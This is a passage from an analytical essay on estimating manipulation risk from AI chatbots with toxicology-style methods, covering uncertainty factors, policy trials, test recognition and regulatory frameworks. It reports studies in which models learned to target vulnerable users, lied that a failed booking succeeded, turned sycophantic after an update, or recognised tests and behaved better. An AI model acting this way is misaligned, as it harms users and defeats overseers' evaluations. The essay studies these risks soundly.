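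Other evidence supports this reply. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* (Nielsen, Heiger-Bernays and colleagues, 2023) describes an analysis of more than 600 chemicals. At most of the official reference doses, the upper estimate of the risk was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. For some it was below 1 in 10,000, and the highest was 62%. *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* calculates a reference dose for the industrial chemical HFPO-DA. The conventional method gives 0.001 mg/kg/day, and the probabilistic method gives 0.0005, which is twice as strict.

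Multiplying tenfold factors together is therefore overcautious only if each factor is already close to a worst case. Anyone who proposes similar factors for manipulation should state how often they expect each one to be too small.

### Uncertainty factors for manipulation

Chiu and Slob point out that a single uncertainty factor can mix an adjustment for a known average difference, variation between people, and uncertainty about either of these. Estimates of manipulation risk would need at least four factors, and it helps to keep the three components separate.

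| Extrapolation | Nearest factor in toxicology | What could change the effect | Data that could set the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory to field | Animals to humans | Attention, real stakes, competing information | Laboratory and field trials with the same model and issue |
| One country to another | Variation among humans | Language, institutions, trust in AI | Separate risk differences for many countries |
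| Average to vulnerable users | Variation among humans | Susceptibility | Repeated measurements of the same people, including groups that trials usually exclude |
| Short to long use | Short study to lifetime exposure | Build-up, fading, habit | Random assignment to different periods of use |

The best evidence on the first factor comes from the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which one open conversation had about 10 times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. Part of that gap arose because many people never heard the covert argument. An assessor who divided the laboratory effect by 10 and then multiplied it by the share of people exposed would therefore count low exposure twice. For people who heard the argument because of the hidden instruction, the factor is about 5. The confidence interval for the effect on them reaches zero, so the factor could be as low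 as 2.6 and has no upper limit.

Dividing by this factor lowers the estimated harm, whereas dividing a dose by a toxicological factor makes the safety limit stricter. A cautious assessor would therefore choose a value near the low end of the range.

Akbulut and colleagues recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India, but calculated efficacy for all three countries together. Under explicit steering, the overall excess in belief flips was 17.6 points. If the policy participants who were initially opposed were spread evenly across the countries, the excess for each country would have a margin of error of about 10 points, too wide to show that the chatbot was half as effective in one country as it was overall.

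The factor for vulnerable users depends on the purpose of the estimate. If 2% of users are 20 times as susceptible as everyone else, a limit that protects them needs a factor of 20, but an estimate of the total number of people harmed needs a factor of only 1.38, assuming all users have the same exposure.

Trials on typical participants may not show how large this factor should be. Toxicologists normally allow a factor of 3.2 for differences in how people's bodies process a chemical, but Martin and colleagues report that protecting 99% of people with certain genetic variants would take a factor of up to 52. We can't use the spread in *The Hidden Puppet Master* to set the factor for manipulation either, because it includes random changes in people's answers as well as lasting differences in susceptibility.

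Longer use could increase or reduce the effect. Opinions and attachment would need separate adjustment factors, because only attachment has grown with repeated contact in trials so far. Toxicologists based one distribution for extrapolating from short to long exposure on 61 industrial chemicals. A single chatbot trial gives only one ratio of long-term to short-term effect and doesn't show how much that ratio varies between models or issues.

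Non-explicit steering produced 142,000 more belief flips per million opposed users than the cards did. Dividing by 5 to adjust from laboratory to field gives a rough estimate of 28,000. If that adjustment is uncertain by a factor of three either way, the adjustment between countries by a factor of two, and the adjustment for longer use by a factor of three (all invented figures), the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 5.5 either way, giving a range of 5,200 to 156,000. Removing the uncertainty about countries would reduce that factor only to 4.7, so on these assumptions further field trials and longer trials would be more useful than trials in more countries.

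## Where the comparison with chemicals fails

The range of 5,200 to 156,000 belief flips allows for errors in the inputs, but it still assumes that a method built for chemicals suits chatbots. Toxicologists rely on five assumptions: the agent is the same for everyone, the dose is set before the response, people later encounter the same thing that was tested, the source does not react to the risk estimate, and each person's harm is independent of everyone else's. None of the five holds fully for a chatbot. Better measurement can fix some of these failures, but others require a different kind of model.

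### Tactics tailored to the user

Benzene is the same compound for everyone who inhales it, so if it harms one person more than another, the reason is a difference between the people or in how much they inhaled. A chatbot can write something different to each user, and training can teach it to manipulate only the users who reward it for doing so.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that they trained to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. Most users gave good ratings for sound advice, but some, whom the researchers call gameable, gave them for encouragement to give in. The model's background notes hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent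 on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This model scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. A test that draws users at random can easily miss a model's targeting of gameable users, since 50 random conversations have a 36% chance of including none. Running more conversations won't help if none of the simulated users shows any sign of vulnerability.

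Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, extended the experiment to eleven open-weight models and three settings, with half of the users gameable. They measured targeting by how much more harmful the replies were to gameable users than to everyone else. In the therapy setting, larger models targeted gameable users less (rank correlation −0.84). When the model was a general assistant giving advice about risky behaviour or answering political questions, larger models targeted them more (0.81 and 0.72). The therapy notes described users' weaknesses explicitly, but in the other two settings the model had to infer them from how people wrote. The researchers attribute the reversal partly to this difference and partly to the role they gave the model. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would learn to target people.

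Both studies used simulated users and models that are small by current standards. There is some evidence that real users create the same incentive. Sharma and colleagues found that people rated potentially disempowering conversations favourably, and they warn that training on such ratings could reward the wrong behaviour. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and the researchers could not tell how the same people would have rated a different reply. The evidence is far from showing that any chatbot in public use singles out susceptible people.

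Models can also adapt to users without being trained to target them. *The Company You Keep* (2026) cites research in which language models changed their wording when users showed a personality trait. The evidence that tailored messages persuade better is less clear. According to the review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but other large studies found that tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways to tailor messages: putting each participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, training models on personal data, and using a reward model to pick the reply that best suited the person. All the gains were small compared with those from larger models and from training for persuasion.

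In the donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a model that misjudges its user may lose influence by tailoring. One explanation for the conflicting results, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), is that tailoring to someone's age or opinions should not help if those traits matter little to them. Personality and moral values may be better targets. The evidence is also thin, as *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly implemented personalisation.

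The small average gains are reassuring about tailored arguments, but they don't rule out harm from targeting. Williams and colleagues showed a model that gives most people honest advice and a few people harmful encouragement. Personalisation studies usually compare tailored and generic messages across all participants, so even a large effect on 2% of users would look small in the average.

The sum over user groups in the conditional formula can handle this if evaluators measure the tactic rate separately in each group. One way is to send a model pairs of conversations that differ only in signs of vulnerability and compare the replies, so that every pair tests for targeting. It is hard to know which signs to vary. Williams and colleagues found that the model still learned to target people when the notes did not describe them as gullible, so it can evidently learn from other cues. An outside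 evaluator might never guess the cue, but a developer can look for it in the training conversations.

### A dose that depends on the response

An experimenter who feeds a chemical to rats chooses the dose before seeing the effect, but a chatbot writes each message after reading the user's reaction to the last one, so the response also changes the dose. El-Sayed and colleagues count this back-and-forth among the reasons generative AI poses a new kind of persuasion risk. The system can adjust its tactics to the user in real time, and over a long conversation it can persuade in steps too small to notice.

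This undermines the obvious way to analyse transcripts, which is to regress the outcome on the number of tactics. If a model appeals to guilt mainly when people resist, these appeals will seem to make persuasion fail, as may have happened in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Comparing only people who resisted equally may not solve the problem, because earlier appeals to guilt may have caused some of that resistance. The comparison would then leave out part of the appeals' effect.

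An invented example shows how far off both methods can be. A chatbot sends each user two messages, and for a random half of users, the first message appeals to guilt. Of those users, 60% push back, compared with 20% of the others. In its second message, the chatbot appeals to guilt with 80% of the users who pushed back and 20% of those who didn't. Without any appeals to guilt, 10% of users who push back change their minds, compared with 50% of those who don't. Each appeal to guilt adds 5 percentage points to either rate.

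| Method of comparing guilt in both messages with guilt in neither | Estimated effect on the share who change their minds |
|---|---|
| Compare all users, ignoring whether they pushed back | −21.9 points |
| Compare only users who reacted to the first message in the same way | +10 points |
| Randomly assign users to "always guilt" or "never guilt" | −6 points |

The true effect is −6 points, because 36% of users would change their minds if the chatbot always used guilt and 42% if it never did. Comparing all users exaggerates the loss because it counts the effect of the resistance that prompted the second appeal as an effect of that appeal. Comparing users within groups leaves out the resistance that the first appeal provoked, so the estimate has the wrong sign.

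"Always guilt" and "never guilt" are policies, or rules for choosing every reply in a conversation. Randomising policies works because the measured effect covers everything that follows from the rule, including the user's reactions and the chatbot's responses to them. Randomising single messages measures only the effect of those messages. In the example, a trial that randomised only the second message would show that guilt adds 5 points, which is true of that message but misleading about the policy. The experiment suggested earlier, in which a company randomly replaces manipulative drafts with honest rewrites, has the same limitation.

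In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation by randomising whole policies. For five days, 992 people talked about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Each was assigned a chatbot with no memory, one with summaries of their earlier conversations, or one with a profile based on a survey. People who confide more give a chatbot with memory more personal detail to use, so a regression on the amount of such detail in its replies would have had the problem described above. Comparing the three assigned groups avoids it. Feelings of closeness and judgements of the chatbot's competence changed mainly with repeated contact, not with personalisation, although personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show how people's answers would have changed over five days without one.

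A policy trial compares two or three rules, and its result applies only to those rules. It produces a dose-response curve only if researchers test several strengths of the same rule, as they did in the trial of relationship-seeking chatbots with five settings.

When a trial is impossible, better statistics can help. Epidemiologists know the problem from factories, where workers who get ill from a substance tend to leave, so the people with the longest exposure look unusually healthy. Some statistical methods would recover the −6 points from ordinary records, as long as the records include everything that influenced both the later exposure and the outcome. Chatbot logs are well suited to this because a model writes its reply from text that the operator can store, whereas a doctor may choose a drug because of an impression that never reaches the patient's file. The operator could replay a conversation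 up to a given point, generate the next reply a hundred times, and count how many replies use guilt. These methods fail where that count is close to 0 or 100, because almost no similar conversations will have continued differently.

Susceptibility can also change over time. Asif and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to manipulation depends on framing and context and is not necessarily a fixed trait, and found that some effects were still present a week later. A person in the low-risk group in January may belong in the high-risk group by March because of the conversations in between. A formula with fixed groups does not capture such changes, but a policy trial does if it lasts long enough.

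### A model that changes or recognises the test

Benzene of known purity should behave in a factory as it did in the laboratory, but a chatbot's behaviour can change overnight while its name stays the same. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

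OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally looked good in tests on fixed sets of questions, and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to release the update. Three days after the rollout began, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation, to limit the damage. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

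OpenAI tested the right model for the wrong things, and as far as anyone knows, test recognition did not cause this failure. The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to produce the sycophancy. A trial that measures whether users like the new version can't detect a fault that makes them like it more. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

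The case shows how quickly a measurement used in a risk estimate can go out of date. GPT-4o had received five major updates in less than a year. Within one week, users went from the old version to the sycophantic one, then to the same sycophantic version with a new system prompt, and then back to the old version. An efficacy trial from early April would not have applied to the model people were using on 26 April.

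AI models may also recognise that they are being tested, a problem that chemicals never pose. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), prompted by the incident in its cyber security tests that summer. The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and read their reasoning for two kinds of suspicion. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more than it would in reality, because it believes nobody can get hurt. A model that thinks someone is testing its conduct may behave better than it otherwise would. These errors run in opposite directions, so an assessor can't correct for them by adding a safety margin on one side.

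OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its conduct, but identified such a test 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for. Anthropic's newer models misbehaved less but also suspected a test far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the models had improved or had only become better at recognising tests. The scenarios were all cybersecurity challenges, and the researchers had to rely on what the models wrote about themselves, so the percentages may not carry over to conversations about money or politics.

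A simple correction shows what is at stake. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests, never manipulates in those, and behaves normally in the rest. Then:

rate in use = observed rate / (1 − *a*)

If *a* is 2%, the correction is negligible. If it is 45%, the rate in use is 1.8 times the observed rate, and if it is 90%, the rate is ten times as high as observed. The two figures for Mythos 5 would lead to quite different corrections, even though they describe the same model in the same scenarios. The formula doesn't help if the observed rate is zero, but the same reasoning shows that a clean record may be weak evidence. With *a* at 90%, 1,000 tests without manipulation provide only as much evidence as 100.

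Regulators have faced a similar problem with cars, though not with chemicals. In 2015, US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. European regulators later added measurements on the road. The equivalent for chatbots is to sample real conversations, with suitable privacy protection. Even if the model mistakes a user for a tester, the measured rate of manipulation is still the one that users encounter.

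The developer should also state which model version, system prompt and memory settings each estimate applies to, and repeat a small part of the measurement whenever one of them changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of manipulative conversations from 2% to 4%, the developer would need about 1,140 conversations from each version, a small number for a popular chatbot. Detecting a rise from 2 to 4 in 100,000 would take about 1.2 million from each, so a limited release might end before anyone noticed the change.

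### People who react to the estimate

People who want to do harm can use a regulator's safety findings, whereas a chemical does not become more dangerous because a regulator has called it safe. This adds to the problems with the terrorism formula discussed earlier. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that the formula can be a poor guide to spending on protection. It treats the probability of an attack as an input, but that probability depends partly on what the defender does, because an intelligent attacker plans and adapts.

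*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates this with two extreme cases. In one, the attacker reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks and chooses the one in the middle, expecting the defender to have prepared for those at the top, so the ranking makes itself wrong. In the other, the attacker tries whatever the defender considers most likely to succeed. This makes the ranking correct, but a random one would have been just as accurate.

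Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers also learn things for themselves. Suppose attack A has a 30% chance of success, attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which would cut its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's best choice, so under the standard analysis the defender protects only against B. But if the attacker can first find out whether B will work, they will use B in the 60% of cases where it will and switch to A in the rest. Protecting only against B then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while protecting against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

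A propagandist choosing a chatbot is in a similar position. In the persuasion tests described earlier, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never agreed to argue for extreme acts, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. The average compliance rate across the three is about a third, but a propagandist would use the model that complies, and the published results would help them find it. For deliberate misuse, the relevant figure is therefore closer to the highest rate among the available models than to the average.

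Ezell and colleagues, whom Brown and Cox criticise, maintain that all probabilities depend on what the assessor currently knows and that attackers are not fundamentally different from floods in this respect. Brown and Cox object to leaving out what an attacker may learn, but do not deny that an assessor can model it. According to the abstract quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox favours two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. When the attacker's knowledge is too uncertain for that, Brown and Cox suggest robust optimisation, which means choosing the action with the least bad worst case. In the example, that action is to protect lightly against both attacks.

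Ezell's position is stronger for unprompted manipulation, because a chatbot talking to an ordinary user is not studying a risk assessment to find its gaps. Its developer may be studying the assessment, though, and can train the model to score well. Williams and colleagues saw a possible result of this when they used a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In one setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Without the filter, it learned to tell users falsely that the booking had succeeded. The filter stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety training improved the model's benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

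Akbulut and colleagues count eight tactics, which probably would not include the question about the weather or GPT-4o's flattery. Suppose that 8% of a model's responses contain a counted tactic and another 4% contain only an uncounted one. The developer then trains against the counted tactics, and their rate falls to 1% while the rate of uncounted ones rises to 9%. The reported rate drops by almost 90%, but the share of manipulative responses falls only from 12% to 10%.

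To detect such substitution, evaluators could keep part of their list of tactics unpublished and repeat the efficacy trial after retraining. If the counted tactics nearly disappear and the model's influence stays the same, other tactics may have replaced them. The old tactics may also never have contributed much, as the small difference between the two steering conditions might suggest. Reading a sample of the new conversations would help distinguish these explanations.

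### One source for millions of people

The expected number of cases does not depend on whether the cases are related, but how far the actual number could stray from it does. If *n* people each have a probability *p* of harm and the outcomes of any two people have a correlation *ρ*, the variance of the total is:

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

If each of a million users has a 0.1% chance of being harmed, the expected number harmed is 1,000. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, so the total will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. A correlation of 0.001 between cases raises the standard deviation to about 1,000. A change like the GPT-4o update, which reached its users within days, could produce such a correlation. OpenAI acknowledged after the update that many people depend on a single system for guidance.

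Toxicology already deals with shared exposure, since one contaminated reservoir can poison a city. An assessor can account for it by reporting the distribution of total harm as well as the mean. Harms to groups are harder to include because they may not equal the sum of harms to individuals. El-Sayed and colleagues list political and sociocultural harms from AI persuasion alongside individual harms such as financial loss.

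Elections are the clearest case. Suppose a chatbot moves 5,000 votes from the leading candidate to the runner-up in each of two elections, which cuts the lead by 10,000. If the lead would have been 8,000 in the first election and 200,000 in the second, the chatbot changes only the first result. If it had instead moved 2,500 voters in each direction, it would still have influenced 5,000 people, but neither result would change. An estimate that only counts changed minds can't distinguish these cases. The assessor would need to record the direction of each change and treat the election result as a separate outcome with its own probability and severity.

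People also influence each other after using a chatbot. This can do good as well as harm. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), for example, reports that a personalised model made the beliefs in a network more accurate. A trial that treats participants as isolated will miss this influence. Assigning whole towns or workplaces to different versions of a chatbot would capture it, but would require far more people.

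### Metabolism, drug resistance and epidemics

A toxicologist might object that the field has long dealt with complications like these. The liver converts one substance into several others, some more poisonous than the original, and this process varies from person to person. Repeated exposure can change the liver's enzymes, so that one dose alters the effect of the next. Regulators allow for sensitive groups, and they often add up the hazard quotients of the substances in a mixture. Three substances with quotients of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 are each below the limit of 1, but their total of 1.2 exceeds it.

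The comparison with chemicals accounts well for people responding differently to the same message, but less well for targeting. A liver does not produce more of a poison because the poison worked, whereas training on user ratings strengthens whatever behavior earned good ratings. Training therefore produces the link between dose and susceptibility, and the next round may change it. The rule for mixtures doesn't transfer well either, since the effects of persuasion strategies did not simply add up in the petition experiments.

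Drug resistance is a closer model for tactics that change under pressure. An antibiotic kills the bacteria sensitive to it and leaves the others to multiply. Similarly, a filter on training data removes the conversations it flags as harmful, and training then strengthens what is left, which in the booking experiment was the subtler tactic. Doctors respond to resistance by monitoring which strains survive treatment and holding some drugs in reserve. Evaluators could likewise examine the conversations that pass the filter and withhold some of their tests from the developer. The comparison fails for operators who plan ahead, because a scammer can prepare for a safeguard before it exists, whereas bacteria adapt only after the drug has begun to work.

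For beliefs that people pass on, epidemic models have something toxicology lacks, the reproduction number *R*. This is the average number of further people whom each affected person affects. If *R* stays constant below 1, the total number of cases is:

direct cases / (1 − *R*)

If a chatbot changes 10,000 minds directly and each person convinced goes on to convince an average of *R* others, the total is 12,500 when *R* is 0.2 and 20,000 when *R* is 0.5. When *R* is above 1, the belief spreads until few people are left to convince, and the number of direct cases hardly affects the total. The model suits a rumour or a conspiracy theory better than a bad investment or a feeling of attachment, which people are less likely to pass on. Trials that question only the chatbot's users cannot measure *R*. Researchers could randomly assign one member of each couple to a persuasive or a neutral chatbot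 and question both partners. If the persuasive version changed the minds of an extra 10% of users and an extra 2% of partners, *R* would be at least 0.2, and an estimate based on users alone would miss at least a fifth of the cases.

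## Whether decisions should rest on one number

After allowing for targeting, feedback and shared sources, an assessor gives the result to someone who decides whether to release, restrict or ban a model. The result could be a single figure, such as the expected number of people harmed per year, or a profile that lists efficacy, tactic rate and reach separately. Because the decision has only a few possible outcomes, someone has to weigh the measurements against each other. The assessor can do this with a published formula, or the decision-maker can use judgement.

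### What a single estimate makes easier

People most often want a single figure so they can compare models. A profile of separate measurements ranks one model above another only if that model does better on every measure. If one model uses fewer manipulative tactics but changes more minds, someone has to decide how much each result matters before the models can be ranked.

Models can still be compared when their estimates have wide ranges. The earlier estimate of 28,000 belief flips per million opposed users was uncertain by a factor of about 5.5, because little is known about how laboratory effects carry over to everyday use, other countries and longer use. If a second model had half the effect in the same laboratory test, its estimate would be 14,000, and the two ranges would overlap heavily. But if the same unknown corrections apply to both models, they cancel out in the ratio between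 the estimates, and the first model is still twice as influential. The ranking would be wrong only if the laboratory results were misleading or the corrections differed a lot between the models.

Uncertainty matters more when a regulator compares an estimate with a fixed limit. If the limit were 50,000 flips per million, the estimate of 28,000 would be below it, but there would still be about a 1 in 4 chance that the true number was above it. A regulator who wanted to be 95% sure that the true number was below the limit would have to reject the model, because the 95% upper bound is about 118,000. The limit therefore needs a rule for how sure the regulator must be.

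Setting a separate limit for each measurement avoids a combined estimate, but it can block a less harmful system while allowing a more harmful one. Suppose a regulator allows tactics to reach at most 5% of users and to harm at most 10% of the people they reach. These limits would block a system at 6% and 1%, which harms 600 people per million users, but allow one at 4.9% and 9.9%, which harms about 4,850.

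A stated limit on total risk also makes companies easier to hold to account. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company that doesn't state how much risk it will accept sets the level implicitly through its choice of safeguards, so outsiders can't easily examine it. A stated limit also shows when the company later relaxes its standards. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta scored 0% for expressing their limits as a product of probability and severity, and xAI scored 50%. The later review of twelve companies' frameworks scored each below 25% for defining a limit of any kind.

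An estimate can also show what a safeguard achieves, which is one reason the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) favours numerical estimates where possible. In the earlier example, 2% of users were highly susceptible and tactics harmed about 4,200 people per million. One safeguard might halve the tactic rate for everyone, and another might eliminate tactics only for the susceptible group. Both would cut the average tactic rate from about 2% to about 1%, so a profile of averages would show no difference between them. But the first would prevent 2,100 cases of harm and the second 4,000.

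### The case for separate results

Akbulut and colleagues argue for studying efficacy and propensity separately, because neither can substitute for the other. Separate results also help a developer choose a remedy. If a model changes many minds but rarely uses manipulative tactics, training it to avoid those tactics will probably not reduce its influence much. A developer who saw only a single figure for total influence could not tell that this was the case.

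Combining results from different subjects can be equally misleading. King reports that success in one domain did not predict success in another. Under non-explicit steering, the rate of belief flips was 27.1 percentage points higher than with the cards in finance, 14.2 higher in public policy and 5.6 lower in health. The average difference, 11.9 points, describes none of the three. Weighting the domains by how often people discuss them would still produce a poor guide for a company that wants to build a financial adviser.

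A profile also lets readers apply their own weights to process harm and outcome harm, which is an advantage when people disagree about values. But they may do so without noticing. An official who has little time may react to the most striking of the three figures, and a company can put its most flattering figure in the headline. A formula at least makes the weights explicit, so others can object to them.

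### What European rules accept

The EU AI Act treats risk as a quantity in its definition, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces, but its ban on manipulative systems works as a checklist. According to the original text of Article 5, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the ban applies to a system if:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
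- its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that all the conditions must be met, so an extreme result on one cannot make up for failing another. A tactic rate is evidence for the first condition and a risk difference is evidence for the third, but neither is evidence of significant harm. Reach is not a condition, since significant harm to one person can be enough. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It does not require a manipulative technique, so a low tactic rate would not be a defence.

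Enforcement so far gives little indication of how much evidence regulators would want. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have further obligations, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. They can meet these obligations by signing a voluntary code. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyber attacks. The chapter's list of risk sources includes all three measurements: a model's capability to manipulate, persuade or deceive; its tendency to use capabilities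 in harmful ways; and its number of users.

Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each risk. They can express these estimates in many formats, such as a probability distribution, a table entry like "unlikely" and "high", or a single word like "moderate". Two companies could therefore both comply but produce estimates that can't be compared with each other.

The rules are narrower when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must define risk tiers by capabilities, and may add propensities or risk estimates. It must also consider the rest of its evidence and leave a safety margin, but it doesn't have to set a tier for how often the model manipulates or how many people it could harm. A developer could therefore measure efficacy, propensity and reach, as the chapter encourages, and still base its tiers on efficacy alone.

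### Google DeepMind's threshold

The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, listed weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and autonomous behaviour, but not manipulation, as the areas of risk on which developers were converging in mid-2025.

In September 2025, Google added a manipulation threshold to its Critical Capability Levels, each of which is the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts.

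Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation level. The model was more effective than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and it stayed below the early-warning alert threshold. The company says that the level is exploratory and that the assessment covers only outcome harms because the framework focuses on capabilities. The tactic rates that Akbulut and colleagues published four months later were not used to reach this conclusion.

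Comparing each model with its predecessors can miss a gradual rise. In an experiment the size of the policy study, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be about 6 percentage points. Five successive models could each be 3 points more effective than the last, a total increase of 15 points, without any step being statistically significant. A fixed alert threshold would catch this, but the company can update the threshold if it judges that a model is still far from the critical level.

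The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives propensity and reach only a limited role. The company considers propensities when it identifies risks, but when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, it mentions them only for misalignment and for models that could speed up AI research. A model that has not reached any of the framework's levels counts as acceptable for release, however many people will use it. The scope of the release matters only after a model reaches a misuse level, such as the one for manipulation.

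The capability test could miss weak effects on very large populations. If a model without exceptional manipulative ability led 1 in every 100,000 users to make a harmful decision, a billion users would make 10,000 such decisions. Google's framework covers only severe risks, and the company has other policies for lesser ones, so this omission may be deliberate. But passing the test does not show that the total harm is small.

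For models that do reach a misuse level, the company also considers which capabilities and safeguards other public models have. If similar models are available with few safeguards, it considers its own release likely to add little risk. This is reasonable if users would otherwise turn to those models. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that such comparisons could lower standards across the industry. If every company measures itself against the others, each can conclude that its own release adds little risk while the total risk grows.

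### Two scores and what they leave out

A success rate can leave out who was persuaded and by how much. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten models tested by the Shanghai AI Laboratory succeeded in 82.2% to 98.8% of attempts to reverse an attitude. The target was another AI model, not a person, and any movement in the intended direction counted as a success, however small.

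The rate therefore depends heavily on the target. Liu and colleagues attribute the high success rates to AI models' tendency to comply, and they trained two models to resist. Before this training, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model each shifted one target's opinion by an average of 3.33 points. Afterwards, the same two persuaders no longer looked equally capable, because GPT-4o shifted the target's opinion by 1.83 points and the Mistral model by 1.00.

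The ranking also depends on the task. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate at reversing attitudes but the highest at manipulating a vote, at 94.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first on the attitude test and came seventh on the vote test. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two tests is only about 0.1. A combined persuasion score would put most models near the middle and hide how much their rankings differ between the tests. Neither success rate measures how often the models used manipulative tactics or how they would affect people.

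The second example is the risk score from 1 to 64 mentioned earlier, which comes from the chip company NVIDIA. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, calculate it as:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency gets 1 to 4 points, and each of the other four components gets 0.5, 1 or 2. The first bracket is supposed to represent severity, but it doesn't include how bad the harm is or how many people suffer it. A permanent harm that develops gradually gets 2.5 points (2 + 0.5), the same as a brief harm that starts instantly (0.5 + 2). If the other components are equal, years of growing dependence on a chatbot would score the same as a moment of sudden alarm.

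Safeguards can lower the score without preventing any harm. The worst possible hazard scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If a watermark made that hazard easy to detect, the last factor would fall from 4 to 2.5 and the score to 40, although the hazard would be just as frequent and severe. Detection may help people respond, but a reader who sees only the score of 40 can't tell whether the company prevented harm or made harm easier to notice.

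The document's template gives disinformation a score of 49, which the formula cannot produce because its possible scores jump from 48 to 64. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact score for one risk provides little insight, and that the scores are for comparing models and types of risk. But even these comparisons are unreliable if a score leaves out the size of the harm.

A related problem is that risk matrices, which the EU code also accepts, can give a higher rating to a smaller expected loss. They sort probability and severity into bands and rate each combination. If the middle bands run from 1% to 10% for probability and from €100 to €10,000 for losses, a 9% chance of losing €9,000 falls in the middle band on both scales. An 11% chance of losing €110 falls in the top band for probability and the middle band for severity, so it gets the higher rating, even though its expected loss is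 about €12, compared with €810 for the first risk.

Cox has shown that such reversals are a general weakness of risk matrices. They are most serious when frequent harms are mild and severe harms are rare, and a matrix can then do worse than chance. Manipulation may well follow this pattern, often causing useless purchases but rarely ruining lives.

### Who chooses the default assumptions

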